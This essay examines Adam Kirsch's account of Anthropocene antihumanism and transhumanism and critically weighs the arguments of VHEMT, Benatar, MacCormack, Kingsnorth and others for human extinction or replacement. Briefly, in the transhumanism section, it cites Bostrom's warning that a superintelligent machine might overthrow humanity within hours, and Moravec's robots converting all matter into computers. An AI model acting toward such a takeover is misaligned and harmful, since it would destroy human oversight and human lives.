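# Adam Kirsch on Anthropocene antihumanism and the wish for human extinction

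## What does Kirsch mean by Anthropocene antihumanism?

Adam Kirsch is an American poet and literary critic, and an editor of the Wall Street Journal's weekend review section. In January 2023 he published a book, *The Revolt Against Humanity: Imagining a Future Without Us*, and an essay adapted from it in The Atlantic, *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*. Both are about people who think that humanity's reign on Earth will soon end and that we should welcome this. Kirsch sorts them into two camps. Anthropocene antihumanists reach this view through revulsion at what humans have done to nature. Transhumanists want technology to carry intelligent life beyond Homo sapiens, by altering humans or by creating new minds. He calls the two together the revolt against humanity. He told City Journal (2023) that he was arguing neither for these ideas nor against them, so the reasoning below is his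 reconstruction of other people's views.

Kirsch's essay opens with the meaning "antihumanism" already had in philosophy. Michel Foucault wrote in *The Order of Things* (1966) that "man" was a recent invention and perhaps near its end. He meant the concept through which Europeans had understood themselves since the 18th century, and he expected another concept to replace it, which assumes that people will still be around to hold it. Kirsch's antihumanists don't assume this. They reject humanism, which for Kirsch is the belief that human beings are the source of value and that reason and freedom should guide them, and many also stop wishing for the species to continue. Kirsch applies the term both to those who look forward to extinction and to those who expect survivors but no civilization.

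### The Anthropocene and the geologists

The other half of the name comes from Earth science. Around 2000, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed that human influence had grown so large that the planet had entered a new epoch, the Anthropocene. *The scientific life of Anthropocene beyond stratigraphy* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), by the philosopher of science José Luis Granados Mateo, describes this as a diagnosis of the whole Earth system that preceded the search for a matching layer of rock or mud. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences adopted the word enthusiastically, and Kirsch uses their version of the idea, which is that humans, who were once made by nature, now make it.

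Geologists have declined to make the Anthropocene an official epoch. On their timescale, we still live in the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago when the last great glaciers retreated. A working group set up in 2009 spent some fourteen years on a proposal to end the Holocene in 1952, and chose as its marker the plutonium that bomb tests had left in the bed of Crawford Lake, Ontario. On 4 March 2024, the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4. Zhong's *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?* (2024), in the New York Times, reported two abstentions, based on an early internal tally. The official statement, which Climate & Capitalism reprinted in *Top geology body denies appeal, rejects Anthropocene proposal* (2024), reported three abstentions and three members who did not vote.

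The losing side complained that the subcommission had cut discussion short and that many voters had outstayed their terms. The International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) still approved the result on 20 March, adding that "Anthropocene" would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system." The 2024 decision stands but is still disputed. In October 2026, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) reported on the Israeli science site Hayadan, the historian of science Jürgen Renn and three colleagues called for the release of unpublished documents and an independent review, while officials involved in the decision maintained that they had followed the rules.

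None of this does much to weaken Kirsch's argument, which depends on the idea that humans now shape the planet and not on a formal epoch. In the City Journal interview, fourteen months before the vote, he remarked that geologists did not universally accept the epoch. The voters did not dispute the human impact either. Erle Ellis, an ecologist who had resigned from the working group over the proposal, wrote in The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch* (2024) that the vote had no bearing on the evidence that societies are transforming the Earth. Several of those who voted no thought 1952 was far too late a starting date because farming and the colonization of the Americas had already changed the planet, a reason that also matters for the question of blame.

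### From Rachel Carson to a world without people

Kirsch gets from ordinary environmentalism to the wish for a world without humans in five steps. Some can be settled by evidence, while others are judgments about what matters, and the argument fairly often shifts between the two.

Kirsch starts with Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962) exposed the dangers of the pesticide DDT and helped launch the modern environmental movement. Carson complained of humanity's heedless pace, but she did not deny people the right to use pesticides. She asked for methods that would not "destroy us along with the insects." This kind of environmentalism is meliorist, meaning that it tries to make things better for humans as well as everything else. This seems right as intellectual history, and Kirsch uses it as the baseline from which the antihumanists depart.

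People have known since the late 1940s that they could annihilate themselves in a nuclear war, but that danger comes from hatred and violence, which everyone considers vices. Climate change also comes from things most people consider good, which Kirsch lists as "prosperity, comfort, increase of our kind." The Bible forbids killing and commands people to be fruitful and multiply. If multiplying takes irreplaceable resources from future generations and other species, Kirsch reasons, it starts to look like a form of killing, and humans can flourish only at the expense of the rest of nature.

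The claim about motive is factual and hard to dispute, since people burn fuel to keep warm and clear land to grow food. The zero-sum claim is much weaker, because how much damage a warm house does depends on what heats it. One of Kirsch's own examples of human reach, the thinning of the ozone layer, counts against him on this point. People replaced the chemicals that were damaging the layer without giving up their refrigerators, and Kirsch acknowledged to City Journal that it was starting to recover.

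Kirsch's answer is mostly political pessimism. According to the philosopher Ian James Kidd's review *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch* (2023), Kirsch thinks that even modest climate goals will probably go unmet and that limiting human appetites is the hardest task in politics. Left-liberal writers such as Naomi Klein want curbs on corporate power and more equality, but Kirsch doubts that either will arrive in time. He also thinks, as the philosopher David Cooper notes in *A World Beyond Us* (2023), that large technological or economic rescues extend human management of the planet and so push us further into the Anthropocene. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants nature left alone, but much less of one for someone who, like Carson, wants people and other species to survive together.

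Kirsch then turns to the disappearance of nature itself. The activist Bill McKibben argued in *The End of Nature* (1989) that the traditional idea of nature, a "world entirely independent of us," was about to go extinct. The legal scholar Jedediah Purdy wrote in *After Nature* (2015) that there is "no more nature that stands apart from human beings," because we shape everything from the upper atmosphere to the deep sea. Kirsch gives the example of plastic on the ocean floor. He thinks the loss is spiritual as well as practical, because for many secular people nature had replaced God as the thing that humbled them and lifted them out of themselves.

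Humans have affected nearly every part of the planet, but they don't control it, as Kirsch's language often implies. He writes that the survival of the fittest now means the survival of what is most useful to humans, yet rats and drug-resistant bacteria thrive without being useful to us. He told City Journal that cows and chickens outweigh all other life on Earth. They outweigh wild mammals and wild birds, but plants make up most of the planet's living matter. Charles Rubin, in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* (The New Atlantis, 2023), finds the "end of nature" overstated for a related reason. People who expect an environmental catastrophe usually believe that nature is powerful enough to harm us if we meddle with it, which means that it has not ended.

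Kirsch concludes from this that humanity can no longer count as part of nature and must be seen as "an antinatural force" that has usurped the processes that used to govern life and replaced them with its own will. This is the weakest inference in the argument. Purdy, whom Kirsch quotes in support, holds that the divide between people and the natural world is no longer useful or accurate. Without that divide, humans cannot be outside nature.

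A huge effect also doesn't make its cause unnatural. The geologists who prefer to call the Anthropocene an "event" compare it to the Great Oxidation, more than two billion years ago, when oxygen first built up in the air. Microbes caused this, probably harming many other microbes, and nobody thinks that made them unnatural. An antihumanist could reply that humans, unlike microbes, know what they are doing. That is true, and it may make humans morally guilty, but guilt doesn't make a creature less natural.

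The last step is a preference for a world without humanity over a world without nature. Kirsch writes that if we must choose between the two, the most radical antihumanists do not hesitate. The evidence shows that people have altered and damaged nature, but it leaves many options in between, such as protected land or cleaner energy, and most environmental politics is about those options. The antihumanists think they are no longer available. Even if that is right, the preference is a value judgment that no measurement of carbon or species loss could establish. It depends on whether a world can be good with nobody there to appreciate it. Humanists tend to think such a world would be pointless. David Benatar, a philosopher who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, treats that thought as human self-importance.

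### Thunberg and the incurable species

Someone can predict catastrophe without being an antihumanist. Extinction Rebellion, the protest group whose members blocked London commuter trains in October 2019, constantly talks about mass death, and one of its founders, Roger Hallam, uses the word "genocide," but the group is trying to stop it. Kirsch draws the line most clearly with Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist. Her speeches call for action, so she must think that remedies exist and that people can apply them. Kirsch writes that the most committed antihumanists see a corruption deeper than that of today's governments and corporations. They believe that "humanity is essentially a destroyer" and has been since it first appeared (quoted from Kirsch's book by the philosopher Nolen Gertz in Commonweal, 2023).

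So the disagreement is about whether the fault can be corrected. Part of the antihumanist claim is historical, and the geologists who found 1952 too recent partly support it. Ellis notes that farming began to alter the climate and the variety of living things thousands of years ago. But the word "essentially" implies that no human society could live otherwise, and a history of clearing forests cannot show that, any more than a history of slavery could have shown that abolition was impossible. Thunberg's position requires only that people sometimes change course.

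### Who is to blame, and from whose point of view?

Gertz thinks Kirsch should be more critical of the antihumanists, because they confuse the destructiveness of particular humans with that of humanity in general. Plenty of people take the bus, recycle and watch what they buy, but this makes little difference, because the large-scale behaviour of corporations and governments drives climate change. Gertz prefers the term "Capitalocene," which he takes from Jason W. Moore, Donna Haraway and others, because "Anthropocene," from the Greek *anthropos*, implies that the whole species is to blame. He also objects on political grounds that holding everyone responsible means no one is held responsible, and that a company that can blame human nature need not change anything. In his view, Kirsch mentions Thunberg without working through her challenge.

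Kirsch could reply that he set out to describe a position, and that a believer in it would say oil companies sell to people who want to be warm and to travel, which brings back the point about good aims. Blaming capitalism also seems too narrow. Soviet planners, who had no shareholders, diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, and farmers had felled most of the forest on good cropland long before corporations existed. These replies extend the blame to industrial society, or perhaps to agriculture, but not to the whole species. Human activity and its effects on the planet rose steeply after the Second World War, in what scientists call the Great Acceleration. Human nature didn't change then, but something about how people organized themselves did, and that is what Gertz wants to discuss. His objection holds against the antihumanists, but it is weaker against Kirsch, who can report a bad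 inference without making it.

Cooper makes a stranger and in some ways deeper objection, that speaking of the "despoliation" or "end" of nature already takes a human point of view. He tells of the founder of a Daoist church in the United States who, when asked about the ecological crisis, replied that he did not see one. From a disinterested standpoint, roaches and rocks matter neither more nor less than people and pandas, and the changes of the Anthropocene are only the latest episode in the planet's history. If that is right, people who accuse humanity of arrogance are judging the planet by human preferences while claiming to have given them up.

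The antihumanist can avoid part of this problem, because a complaint on behalf of animals needs no human perspective. A forest fire is bad for an orangutan whether or not a human is watching. But Kirsch describes a contest between human desires and the well-being of all nature, including "soil, stones, and water," and it is hard to say what it would mean for things to go badly for a stone. The spiritual loss that he finds in McKibben is an even weaker basis for antihumanism. If nature matters because it humbles us and takes us out of ourselves, then we are the ones who have lost something, and removing humanity would not give it back to anybody. Antihumanism is easier to defend when it rests on the suffering of animals, but then it no longer treats all things as equals.

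Rubin doubts that the position is new. In the 1980s the deep ecologists, followers of the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, taught that all elements of nature have equal value, at least in principle. One of them, Bill Devall, speculated that Sasquatch might represent "a more mature kind of human." Rubin himself made an argument close to Kirsch's three decades earlier, in *The Green Crusade* (1994), where he argued that this vision and the transhumanist dream of a world run by robots were closely related despite their apparent differences.

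Kirsch admits that the feeling of being out of tune with nature goes back to the Industrial Revolution, but he presents the welcome given to our disappearance as recent. Rubin partly supports him on this. The deep ecologists held most of the same premises forty years ago, but they rarely stressed their antihumanism so openly. They still planned for a human future, and wanted to build coalitions and find ways for people to live within the natural world using less technology. They also recognized that, in a world of predators, nobody could fully put the equal value of living things into practice.

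## Who wants humanity to disappear, and for what reasons?

The deep ecologists planned for a human future, and so do some of the people Kirsch calls antihumanists. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) and the philosophers David Benatar and Patricia MacCormack want the species to end. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth expects industrial civilization to collapse and would welcome it if nature could recover no other way. The theorists Jane Bennett, Timothy Morton and Graham Harman want people to stop regarding humans as special, which doesn't require extinction. Cooper complains that Kirsch largely ignores the difference between total extinction and the end of industrial civilization. The difference is large, and an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

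### Living long and dying out

Les Knight, an environmental activist in Portland, Oregon, founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT, pronounced "vehement") in 1991. Kirsch's Atlantic essay does not mention it, but it is the plainest organized form of the wish he describes. Knight explained its motto, "May we live long and die out," word by word in the movement's first newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (1991). "May" makes it a wish rather than a command, "we" means everybody, not just other people, and "live" refers to people's right to go on living until they die. VHEMT wants humanity to die out through everyone freely deciding to have no more children. A couple who already have six can join by deciding not to have a seventh. The movement keeps no membership list, so nobody knows how many volunteers it has.

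Knight's reason is ecological. He thinks human activity will wipe out millions of other species, and that they could recover if humans disappeared. He says volunteers love babies as much as anyone does, but babies grow into adults, and he thinks people must stop having them for condors and pandas to survive.

Knight rejects killing on moral grounds and also thinks it wouldn't work. The newsletter went to press in January 1991, during the Gulf War, and he called the fighting deplorable. The population was then growing by about 260,000 people a day, so war would have had to kill nearly two million more people a week to hold it steady. When people ask why volunteers don't kill themselves, he replies that volunteers can do more good by living, and adds that some give blood or work to reduce infant mortality.

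Knight insists that volunteers aren't just a bunch of misanthropes, while the anarchist writer Langer, in *Thoughts On Political Misanthropy*, calls his own position political misanthropy. They partly mean different things by the word. Philosophers use "misanthropy" for a strongly negative moral judgment on humanity as a whole, which need not involve hatred of individuals. Knight is a misanthrope in that sense, since he writes that humans are "hopeless as a species," but he seems to be cheerful and to wish people well.

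His case is weaker when it moves from fewer people to none. The newsletter's main chart links the planet's health to the number of humans on it, and VHEMT promises on its website that crowding and shortages will ease as the population shrinks. Both points support reducing the population greatly, but not to zero. A defender could say that a small remnant might multiply and do the same damage again, but the remnant's descendants might have learned from the past.

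Voluntary extinction would also be very hard to achieve. If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half as large as the last, and eight billion people would take some 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to dwindle to a handful. If nobody had children, the last people would die in a little over a century.

If 1% of people, or 80 million, kept having three children per woman and their descendants did the same, this group would grow by half in each generation and reach eight billion in about 340 years. Humanity would therefore not go extinct even if everyone else volunteered.

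Knight considered this problem in 1991 and answered that people don't easily inherit ideas. This is a fair point, since the group in the example grows without outside recruits only if more than two-thirds of its children follow their parents. But VHEMT needs the number of people who want children to fall to zero and stay there, which would be very hard to achieve by persuasion. Knight more or less concedes this. He repeats a joke that the chances of everyone volunteering are "slim and none," but says that having no more children is still the right choice. As advice to an individual, that doesn't depend on extinction, because one fewer child slightly reduces human pressure on other species whatever everyone else does.

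### Benatar's argument from suffering

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, would want people to stop having children even if humans had never harmed a forest. His *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) is the best-known defence of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring new people into existence. Its central argument compares existing with never existing. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. Benatar adds two claims about their absence:

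- The absence of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
- The absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it.

Benatar's argument applies even to someone like Anna, an invented woman who has eighty mostly happy years. She has close friends and work she enjoys, but also a broken leg, some grief and a painful last month. If she had never existed, there would have been none of this pain, and Benatar counts that as good. There would have been no friendships either, but he doesn't count that as bad, because no Anna would have existed to miss them. He therefore considers never existing better than Anna's life, however many happy years she has. He accepts that even a life of pure bliss interrupted by one pinprick would be worse than never existing.

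Human Life Review describes Benatar's asymmetry as the idea that pain always outweighs pleasure, which is a different and cruder claim. The asymmetry is supposed to hold without weighing pain against pleasure, so Benatar can use it to condemn even a life that contains far more pleasure than pain.

Benatar supports the two claims with beliefs many people already hold. Most of us think it would be wrong to conceive a child whose life would be agony, but we don't think couples have a duty to conceive happy children. We feel sad about people suffering on a distant island, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty one. He argues that if the absence of pleasure were bad even with nobody to miss it, we ought to mourn them.

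The most damaging objection holds even if both of his claims are true. If Anna's pleasures are good and their absence is merely not bad, her life has an advantage over never existing, because good is better than not bad. We then still have to weigh her pleasures against her pains, and the pleasures would probably be much greater.

Benatar anticipated this objection and replied by comparing two people, Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who would recover slowly but never falls ill. A quick recovery is good for Sick, but it doesn't make Sick better off than Healthy, who doesn't need it. Benatar says that pleasure is likewise good for people who exist but gives them no advantage over never having existed.

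This reply has attracted a lot of attention. The University of Cape Town's list of responses to Benatar includes at least eight articles from a single 2012 issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, among them Skott Brill's "Sick and Healthy." The comparison is weak because quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy for illness, while friendship doesn't seem to be a remedy for anything. Benatar can still ask why we don't mourn the happy people missing from the empty island. His critics can answer that we have stronger duties to prevent suffering than to create happiness, and that we reserve our sadness for people who exist. Neither explanation requires his view of absent pleasure, and the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

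Even if the asymmetry is sound, it doesn't show how large the harm is. Being born into a life whose only pain is one pinprick would be a harm, but too small a one to justify ending a species. Benatar therefore also needs to argue that most lives are much worse than people think. According to the New York Review of Books review of Kirsch's book, Benatar counts even minor discomforts and asks how often anyone feels neither too hot nor too cold. The reviewer points out that someone who is cold can always put on a sweater. People may well overrate their lives, but that wouldn't show that an accurate rating would be negative.

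Benatar also recognizes that extinction would be hard on the last people alive, who would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. His book's section on "Phased Extinction" includes a diagram of the level of harm to the final population. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that he treats this population as one block, although poor people would presumably suffer far more than rich ones. That is a real omission, but Benatar could reply that every generation suffers, and that the last one at least doesn't pass its suffering on.

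Knight and Benatar both think people should stop having babies, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Benatar's argument has nothing to do with the environment. He says the asymmetry applies to every creature that can suffer. By his reasoning, it would also have been better for the condors never to have existed, so the wildlife paradise Knight looks forward to would be full of beings harmed by being born.

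Benatar's misanthropic argument, which he set out in 2015, nine years after the book, fits Kirsch's theme much better. He argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and that humans are such a species. His evidence includes what people do to one another, the animals they kill for food and the damage they do to the environment. "Presumptive" means that strong enough opposing reasons could override the duty. Unlike the asymmetry, this argument depends on how humans behave. If people gave up farming animals, for example, much of this evidence would disappear and the duty would weaken.

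Kirsch draws mostly on Benatar's 2006 book. His Atlantic essay includes Benatar because Benatar denies that our disappearance would deprive the universe of anything unique or valuable. But the essay also traces Anthropocene antihumanism to revulsion at the destruction of nature. That motive fits Benatar's misanthropic argument fairly well, but not the asymmetry, his main argument for the antihumanists' conclusion, which doesn't depend on environmental damage and would have been just as strong, or as weak, in the Stone Age.

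### MacCormack and the question of what to rule out

Patricia MacCormack, an Australian philosopher, shares Knight's concern for other species but uses much angrier language. In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020), she describes humans as parasitic and calls for an end to the human both as a privileged idea and as a species. She would do this mainly by ending reproduction, which she argues would not be eugenics because nobody would have children. She says the remaining people should stop consuming animals and act as caretakers for the planet.

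MacCormack means the book to be less gloomy than this sounds. Alexander writes in *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack* that MacCormack presents extinction as an act of compassion towards all living things and insists that any celebration of death must be mutual and consensual. She also goes further than Knight, who regards suicide as a waste of someone who could be doing some good. In a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *The Environmentalist Revolt against Humanity*, Kirsch reports that MacCormack advocates suicide and euthanasia as well as an end to births.

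MacCormack's premise about harm to animals is serious, since humans kill them in enormous numbers. But it most directly supports giving up meat, which she also demands. To justify extinction, she must also claim that humans can't live without exploiting other creatures, and her own caretakers seem to be a counterexample. If people can spend a century gently looking after the Earth while they die out, it is hard to see why their children could not do the same. Alexander objects that MacCormack judges men, meat-eaters and "breeders" from a fixed and very human moral standpoint that she never examines.

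Kirsch has little enthusiasm for these views. Kidd reports that he calls the rhetoric of some pro-extinction writers "outrageous." MacCormack, for example, is "deeply saddened" that plague and war have never annihilated us. Cooper says Kirsch prefers Benatar's sober logic, but Kirsch doesn't expect that to succeed either. He thinks moral arguments for extinction will fail because of the same selfishness that their proponents criticize.

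This prediction is surely right, but selfishness is a poor explanation for it. Many people reject Benatar's argument because they think it is mistaken, and plenty of parents make large sacrifices for their children. A better explanation is that an argument for universal childlessness can fail if even 1% of people reject it, and hardly any moral argument has ever convinced practically everyone.

Even so, Kirsch agrees with the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook that, given human brutality and destructiveness, we should not treat the question of extinction as "inadmissible." A reviewer for Mises Wire, the online magazine of a free-market institute, thinks this gives the antihumanists too much credit. The reviewer accepts that reason must decide the question, but says that people who propose something this repugnant carry the burden of proof and have not explained why humans should sacrifice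 themselves for plants and animals. These positions are compatible, because we can hear out the arguments for extinction and still hold them to a high standard, which they have not met so far.

### The end of civilization

Paul Kingsnorth, once a mainstream environmentalist, came to think the movement had failed. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine published the manifesto of the Dark Mountain Project, a loose group of writers and artists who expect civilization to end soon. In it, the two write that they do not believe everything will be fine, and are not even sure they want it to be, given what people now mean by progress. Kirsch writes that Kingsnorth welcomes the collapse of civilization if nature can regain its sovereignty no other way, and would choose nature over humanity if he had to.

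That "if" separates him from MacCormack. The New York Review of Books notes that even at its most apocalyptic, Dark Mountain opposes modern industrial life more than the existence of the species. Kidd asks whether the antihumanists want to end humanity or only certain forms of human life. An example of the latter is Rupert Read and Samuel Alexander's *This Civilization Is Finished* (2019), which argues that our carbon-intensive civilization is over but that better ones might follow.

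Kingsnorth's practical advice is also mild. He recommends withdrawing from the fight, living modestly and looking after a small piece of the world, on the principle that "action is not always more effective than inaction." Kidd and Cooper both detect some sympathy for this advice in Kirsch, and it is perhaps the closest his book comes to recommending anything.

Kirsch writes that more than seven billion people cannot be fed and sheltered without modern technology, so a sudden collapse of civilization would kill a huge number of people, probably billions, and leave some survivors. Knight's plan would end the species without killing anyone. Someone who cares mostly about the people now alive should therefore be much more afraid of the future Kingsnorth predicts than of Knight's, even though Knight's goal sounds more extreme. Kingsnorth can reply that he is predicting the collapse and not causing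 it, which is a good defence for predicting it but not for welcoming it.

### Rocks, rubbish and the limits of the category

Bennett, Harman and Morton don't call for anyone's death or childlessness. Harman and Morton belong to a school called object-oriented ontology, which holds that humans have no special status among things and that every object has an inner reality of its own. Someone looking at a ball of cotton encounters only some of its features. Harman thinks the same is true when fire burns the cotton, because the fire has no contact with the cotton's colour or smell. In his view, neither a human mind nor any other object ever has contact with the whole of an object. He therefore says that every object has a "definite inwardness," by which he does not mean that cotton has feelings.

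Bennett, a political theorist, reaches a similar view after a glove, some pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick at a storm drain in Baltimore suddenly seemed alive to her. She wants other people to see matter this way because she thinks that seeing it as dead encourages us to conquer and consume the Earth. She also points out that the human body is itself largely made up of microbes. She hopes people will behave better once they see all this, so she must expect humanity to survive.

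The New York Review of Books critic, who has also written books about transhumanism and apocalyptic anxiety, doubts that object-oriented ontology is antihumanism in Kirsch's sense and says that he stretches his concept almost to breaking point. The philosophy removes the barriers around humanity without calling for its end, and the critic compares it to Buddhism, which denies that anyone has a permanent self and isn't usually accused of hating people. MacCormack's book strengthens the objection, because she is the most extreme antihumanist on Kirsch's list and she rejects a philosophy he groups her with. She is contemptuous of philosophers for whom, as she puts it, a chair is no different from a cow or a human. Alexander thinks this is unfair to them, since they hold that all things are equally objects, which doesn't mean that all objects are equal.

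Kirsch does have a reason for the grouping. In The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he explains that for antihumanists a world without survivors "wouldn't be a tragedy," because there would still be beings in it. The New Atlantis explains how object-oriented ontology supports this view: if everything has some kind of inwardness, only the human kind would vanish with us. Harman's philosophy might therefore make extinction easier to accept for someone who already thought it likely. But being consoled about extinction is far from wanting it, and Kirsch's definition requires his antihumanists to welcome it.

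A narrower category could have drawn the opposite complaint. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, imagines environmentalists protesting that Kirsch has picked out the loud "tail of the distribution," when most of them want humanity to improve, not disappear. He also suggests a reply, that small and extreme groups have often shaped history more than moderates have. This can be true, and Kirsch's comparison with early Christianity relies on something like it. But the reply works only for a group that wants something definite, and including Bennett and Harman makes the revolt look larger but its aim less clear.

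The same problem affects Kirsch's evidence from fiction. In Richard Powers's Pulitzer Prize-winning novel *The Overstory* (2018), some of the environmental activists say that trees are superior to people. Kirsch takes the book's success as a sign that the reading public is embracing antihumanist ideas. The New York Review of Books replies that what characters say is an even worse guide to readers' beliefs than to the author's; many people buy murder mysteries without approving of murder.

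## How does Kirsch contrast this with replacing humans by technology?

The second half of Kirsch's book is about transhumanists, whom most of the people in the first half would find appalling. Kirsch told the Templeton Foundation that he got the idea for the book during the pandemic, when so much of his work and life moved online that he could see how people might one day live without physical bodies.

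Some transhumanists want to alter the body through genetic engineering and nanotechnology until people no longer have to die. Others want to leave the body behind by uploading their minds. A scanner would record the state of every connection between a brain's neurons, and a computer would run that pattern. Still others expect an artificial intelligence that can learn any subject and redesign itself repeatedly until it is more capable than all humans combined.

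These plans differ in how much of us would survive. A person with an altered body is still there, just as a person with a pacemaker is. Uploading is harder to judge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" because he regards patterns of information as the fundamental reality, and on this view your mind is still yours when it runs on silicon. But a computer could run the same pattern twice, and you can't be two people. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* rejects uploading for this reason. If that is right, the computer holds a copy and the original person still dies. An artificial intelligence built from scratch would not be any of us, even for a patternist. Kirsch uses "disappearance" for all of these outcomes, and Cooper also faults him for passing over the difference between a future of cyborgs and one of disembodied machines.

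### Kurzweil's hope and Bostrom's worry

Kurzweil is Kirsch's main example of a hopeful transhumanist. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil, who later became a director of engineering at Google, predicted that humans would merge with superintelligent machines and live as long as they wanted. By the end of this century, he wrote, the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. He hopes to live to see this, and according to The New York Review of Books, he takes a very large number of supplements every day to improve his chances.

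The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a different kind of example. In 2002 he classified the ways humanity could ruin its future, from "bangs" that kill everyone to "whimpers" in which we survive but achieve only a tiny part of what we could have. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calculated that a computer made from all the matter and energy within our reach could perform at least 10<sup>85</sup> operations a second, compared with about 10<sup>17</sup> for the fastest supercomputer of 2020. But he also warned that a machine might overthrow humanity within an hour or two, before its makers realized what was happening, and he wanted people to prevent this.

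In his City Journal interview, Kirsch describes Kurzweil as the hopeful prophet and Bostrom as the student of possible scenarios and of how to keep control. He also writes in The Atlantic that transhumanists await superior machines "with hope or trepidation." But his summary, that antihumanists and transhumanists both imagine "worlds from which we have disappeared, and rightfully so," doesn't fit people who feel trepidation. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord hopes that we can fill other worlds "with life and love and thought," which doesn't require anybody to disappear, but Kirsch explains this hope as a plan to turn the universe into "computronium," a half-joking word for any material that can process information.

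As Kirsch presents them, the two camps disagree on almost everything else:

| | Anthropocene antihumanism | Transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and reason | They got us expelled from Eden | They are the only road back to Eden |
| What has gone wrong | Humans have destroyed nature | Minds are confined to weak, mortal bodies |
| What would be lost if humans vanished tomorrow | Nothing unique or valuable | Perhaps the only intelligence in the universe, before it had produced a successor |
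| What should come after | Nature free of human rule, with no people or with a few survivors | Altered humans, uploaded minds or intelligent machines |

### Does a universe need minds?

Kirsch thinks antihumanists and transhumanists differ mainly over whether the universe can be meaningful without consciousness. Antihumanists believe it can, while transhumanists believe it needs minds to experience and understand it, but don't care whether those minds are human. Kirsch suggests on the transhumanists' behalf that machines might appreciate creation more than we do.

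If humans left the Earth to forests with orangutans and condors in them, it would still have plenty of minds, and someone who cares about animals could call it good without believing that anything matters in the absence of consciousness. To test Kirsch's claim, we have to remove the animals too and leave only trees, moss and fungi. Knight, who wants the condors to recover, would surely be disappointed. Benatar would have to prefer this forest to the one with orangutans, because nothing in it can suffer. The object-oriented philosophers come closest to the belief Kirsch describes, since they think that even a stone has some inwardness, but they don't want humanity to end. So the people who most want us gone mostly don't need the belief that Kirsch calls central.

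Rubin, in The New Atlantis, objects that an Earth without us would have nobody on it aware of its value. He adds that it would have no defence against the next large asteroid, which humans might be able to deflect. The point about awareness is true, but it doesn't prove that the forest would be worthless. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, assuming nobody would ever see either, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Many people agree, although it is hard to imagine the beautiful world without imagining yourself looking at it. Antihumanists would do better to call the forest "good" than "meaningful," which is harder to defend because things usually mean something to somebody.

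Technology that replaced humans could leave an Earth covered in computers, with machine minds and no forests. Rubin describes the roboticist Hans Moravec's version, in which robots convert all matter, living or dead, into computing material as they spread through space. Moravec seems to expect them to run a simulation of the natural world they have absorbed, which Rubin finds rather sentimental. For an antihumanist, this takeover would be about the worst possible outcome, since the machines would finish the destruction that humans began. Benatar would also object if the machines could suffer.

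Transhumanists can call this Earth a success only if the machines are conscious. If the machines calculate without experiencing anything, then by the transhumanists' own standard the planet is as meaningless as bare rock, and we will have given up both people and forests for nothing. Cooper criticizes Kirsch for accepting too quickly that a mind is a system for processing information. He argues that our thoughts and moods are unimaginable apart from practical life in a body. Cooper might be wrong about what machines could feel, but anyone who wants them to replace us needs to be sure before it happens, because nobody would be left to notice a mistake.

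Each camp's ideal future is therefore close to what the other most fears. Both think humans should go, but the antihumanists want nature to take over, while the other camp wants technology to replace us.

### Do both camps think we deserve to go?

Kirsch thinks the agreement goes deeper than this, and by "rightfully so" he implies that both camps have passed judgment on humanity. Cooper replies that transhumanists need not think humans wicked. He compares their view to Kant's view of people before the Enlightenment as "immature" rather than evil. He also points out that if humans were as greedy and short-sighted as antihumanists say, we could hardly look forward to any successors that humans built.

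Kirsch could answer that some transhumanists do find moral fault with humanity. Kidd reports that Ord thinks humanity has great power but lacks the moral capacity to use it wisely. But teachers and parents also want people to become wiser, and that is very different from thinking that people deserve to vanish.

Kirsch has another argument, based on ability rather than guilt. Kurzweil wrote that electronic circuits are more than a million times faster than the switching in mammalian brains. Kirsch calculates that a machine as intelligent as Einstein could then do 2,739 years of Einstein's thinking in a day, and asks what reason there would be for us to go on existing. The arithmetic is right, since a million days is about 2,739 years, but the question assumes that we exist to think quickly. The New York Review of Books calls the idea of human obsolescence a category error for anyone who believes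 that people matter for more than their computing power.

In the Templeton interview, Kirsch makes the more modest claim that both schools see "nothing essential about the existence of Homo sapiens." This view is much easier to defend but also much weaker, because someone can hold it without wanting humans to disappear.

### The appeal of sacrifice

Kirsch argues that both camps offer what religion used to. He told the Templeton Foundation that if humanity is just one thing that happened to evolve, no purpose requires us to continue, and that people find this very hard to live with. Sacrifice is an old way of creating a purpose, because giving something up shows how much we value what we give it up for. Someone who values nature or intelligence above everything can therefore make human existence meaningful by offering to end it. Kirsch calls the result a "post-religious religion."

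This explains well why the idea might attract people, but it doesn't give them a reason to act on it. A father who goes hungry to feed his daughter shows how much she matters to him, but she mattered before he skipped dinner. He also gives up only his own dinner, while people who want the species to end would give up their own future and that of everyone else, most of whom haven't agreed.

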